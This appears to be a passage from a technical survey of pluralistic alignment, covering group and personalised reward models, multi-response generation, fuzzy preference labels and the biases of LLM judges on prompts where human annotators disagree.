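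One remedy would be to measure how far each group falls short of the best result it could get from a model of its own. Chakraborty and colleagues call this shortfall the alignment gap, but their training objective uses the rewards themselves. In the Pell Grant example, minimising the largest shortfall gives the 91% policy in both versions. The groups' shortfalls would still need a common unit, and a small group with extreme preferences could dictate what everyone receives.

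Fitting separate reward models may help even without the max-min step. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju et al., 2026) reports a small simulation of 60 raters, each of whom preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model predicted 46.9% of choices correctly, while separate models for three inferred clusters predicted 67.9%. The gap between the best- and worst-served clusters fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. The simulation had the three preferences built in, so it shows what separate models can do when distinct groups exist, but not whether real annotators form such groups.

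### Personalised rewards

People within a group also disagree, so some developers fit a reward to each user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists personalised reward models among the methods for steerable pluralism. Learning a complete reward function from one person's choices would take too much data, so personalised models learn most of the structure from everybody's choices and estimate only a few numbers for each user.

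Chen and Rege (2024), in *PAL*, represent each person by an "ideal point" in a space of responses that all users share. In the implementation that *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes, the ideal point is a weighted sum of K learned prototypes:

a = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K

reward = f(response) · a

where f turns the response into a list of numbers. Suppose the two numbers stand for length and formality, and the prototypes are (−2, 1), for readers who want short, formal answers, and (2, 0), for readers who want long ones. A user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal point of (−1, 0.75). A long, formal answer at (1, 1) then gets a reward of −0.25, and a short, casual one at (−1, −1) gets +0.25. For a new user, the model has to estimate only the weights.

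Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer the user's numbers from a few answered comparisons. An encoder network reads these and outputs a Gaussian distribution over a vector z, which stands for the user's tastes. The reward model takes z as an extra input:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

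Training rewards accurate predictions of that user's other choices and penalises distributions of z that are far from a common starting distribution. Unlike the variance in a Gaussian reward model, the distribution of z describes uncertainty about a single user, so more answers from that user can reduce it.

The extra input raised accuracy in their tests on two datasets of simulated users, who judged responses by different qualities, such as helpfulness or honesty:

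| Reward model (based on GPT-2) | Accuracy, two users | Accuracy, four users |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 49.8% | 53.5% |
| Distributional, without user information | 49.6% | 52.9% |
| Personalised | 74.8% | 61.5% |

The test strongly favours personalisation, because Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all users agreed. If two users always disagree and appear equally often, a model that can't tell them apart can't beat 50% accuracy. The gain with four users is much smaller, and on ordinary data it would probably be smaller still.

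The model adapts to a new person using their answers to two to eight questions from a fixed set. It was still more accurate than the other methods when a quarter of these answers were wrong. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that large, realistic datasets of diverse users' preferences don't yet exist, and they would like the model to learn from ordinary conversation instead of a survey.

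Personalised rewards also lack a common scale. A reward model can fit one user's choices with large numbers and another's with small ones, and training on both would then favour the first user. Poddar and colleagues replace each reward with the average probability that the user prefers the response to others. This average is the user's own Borda count and always lies between 0 and 1. It puts users on the same scale but loses much of the information about which users care more.

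Personalisation could solve the Pell Grant problem, but not by inference alone. A student's choices between essay outlines probably reveal little about family income, and guessing it from a name or postcode would be unreliable and intrusive. It is simpler to ask whether the student would like information about financial aid, and doing so doesn't require a reward model.

Halpern and colleagues point out that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, so a model that relies on demographic labels will misrepresent many members of each group. Narrower groups contain fewer people, which makes estimates of their opinions less precise. In a survey of 1,000 people, an evenly split opinion has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Dividing the respondents equally by five age bands, two genders and five religions leaves 20 people per group and raises the standard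 error to 11 points. A model could then learn differences between groups that are only sampling noise.

Even accurate personalisation can do harm if it keeps people from seeing views they disagree with. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small ensemble partly because they think extreme personalisation could create echo chambers and deepen polarisation. The risk is greater for political questions than for answer length, so a developer could reasonably personalise style while giving everyone the same range of views on contested subjects.

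### Letting the user choose

A system can avoid guessing what a user wants by offering several responses. Cai and Zheng study how well this can work. A language model writes k responses, the user picks a favourite, and a competing model offers one response of its own. They prove that a suitable model can guarantee that a randomly chosen user prefers one of the k responses with probability at least

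k / (k + 1)

whatever the competitor offers, and that no method can guarantee more in general. One response guarantees 50%, two guarantee 67%, four guarantee 80% and nine guarantee 90%. To see where the limit comes from, suppose the competitor draws its response from the same language model. There are then k + 1 interchangeable responses, and if no two are the same, each has an equal chance of being the user's favourite.

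Generating more responses from an ordinary language model doesn't please more users if strong optimisation has made it give the majority's favourite nearly every time. Cai and Zheng prove that Nash learning from human feedback, described earlier, can fail in this way, with a guarantee that stays at about 50% however many responses it generates. Their alternative trains the model in a game with k + 1 players. Each player is trained to write a response that users prefer to everything the other k players write, so repeating the majority's favourite is a poor strategy when the others have already written it.

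Variance is an advantage when users can choose between responses. If a user sees two responses, each with a mean utility of 1, and picks the better one, the expected utility is 1.28 when both standard deviations are 0.5 and 2.69 when both are 3. These figures hold only if the user's opinions of the two responses are independent. Offering two limericks would add almost nothing because the same people tend to like both, so the developer needs to know which responses appeal to different people.

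The guarantee is theoretical and assumes that people recognise what they want. A student who has never heard of Pell Grants might pass over the answer that mentions them. Reading nine responses also takes time. Cai and Zheng suggest that a second model could choose for the user, but that model would have to predict the user's preferences, which brings back the problems of personalisation.

In *FGD-Align* (2026), Pan, Yu and colleagues train a model on softer labels to keep its responses varied. They turn each judgement into a "fuzzy" number with a low, a central and a high value, so that "A is slightly better" becomes (0.6, 0.7, 0.8) and a tie becomes (0.4, 0.5, 0.6). They combine these numbers across annotators and across criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness into a single soft label for each pair, which they use in direct preference optimisation.

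With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MultiPref, the method was 90.0% accurate on pairs where annotators agreed, compared with 79.5% for ordinary direct preference optimisation with majority labels. Its AUROC for identifying divided pairs was 0.812, compared with 0.751. On prompts that divide annotators, its responses were also more varied than those from the ordinary method or from the model before training. These results are better than those of the reward models discussed earlier, but Pan and colleagues tested on 200 pairs with high agreement and 200 with high disagreement, which is easier than a test that includes the cases in between.

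They also measure how close predictions on divided pairs are to 50%. The trained model scored 0.921, but the model scored 0.920 before training, and a model that always predicted 50% would score a perfect 1. The measure helps detect overconfidence, but it can't show that a model can distinguish divided pairs from others.

Pan and colleagues' method combines votes in a way that can weaken minority preferences, although they describe it as preserving them. Suppose three annotators say that A is slightly better and a fourth says that B is clearly better. A plain average of the central values gives a label of 0.55. The method ranks annotators by their closeness to a consensus that discounts outliers. With the published settings, the dissenter gets about 7% of the weight instead of 25%, which raises the label to about 0.65. This is sensible if the fourth annotator made a mistake, but it weakens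 a minority's vote if the disagreement is real.

### AI judges on divided pairs

A developer who adopts any of these approaches has to test the result, and many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Zhang and colleagues gave such a judge pairs of responses on which they already had several human opinions. They counted how often it named a winner instead of calling a tie:

| Human opinions of the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
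|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Divided, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner about as often when people were divided as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often for divided pairs, except those with significant preferences on both sides. Picking a winner can be right even when people disagree, since a pair that splits 3 to 1 has a majority favourite. But a benchmark then records the contested win as if everyone agreed with it.

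The judge's choices also follow consistent patterns. When people disagreed about a pair in which one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. It rated refusals higher when they suggested professional help and lower when they simply stated an inability to comply.

This penalises developers who deliberately set a consistent policy for divisive prompts, such as refusing whenever a significant number of people think the model should, or asking what the user means when a question has several readings. On ambiguous prompts, a judge that scored responses from 1 to 10 gave an average of 8.48 to those that answered several readings (Overton responses) and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification, although either can be a reasonable way to handle ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask people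 to rate the same responses, so users may share the judge's preference to some extent.

Zhang and colleagues used their categorical reward model to rank the prompts in WildBench by how strongly they were likely to divide people, then read the top 5% (50 prompts). In 21 of these, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's judge favoured compliance every time. Eight were ambiguous, and a model that asked for clarification on six of those lost on five. The 21 disputed refusals make up only about 2% of the benchmark, so they would barely change a model's overall score. The bias could matter much more if developers used the same judge to provide training rewards, because the language model would learn never to refuse or ask for clarification.

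Zhang and colleagues propose removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would stop the judge from penalising a reasonable policy, but the benchmark would no longer test how models handle disagreement. A separate test could use those prompts to compare a model's behaviour with each group's views. An overall average can hide errors about individual groups. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model that reverses the two figures still matches the overall share of 50%.
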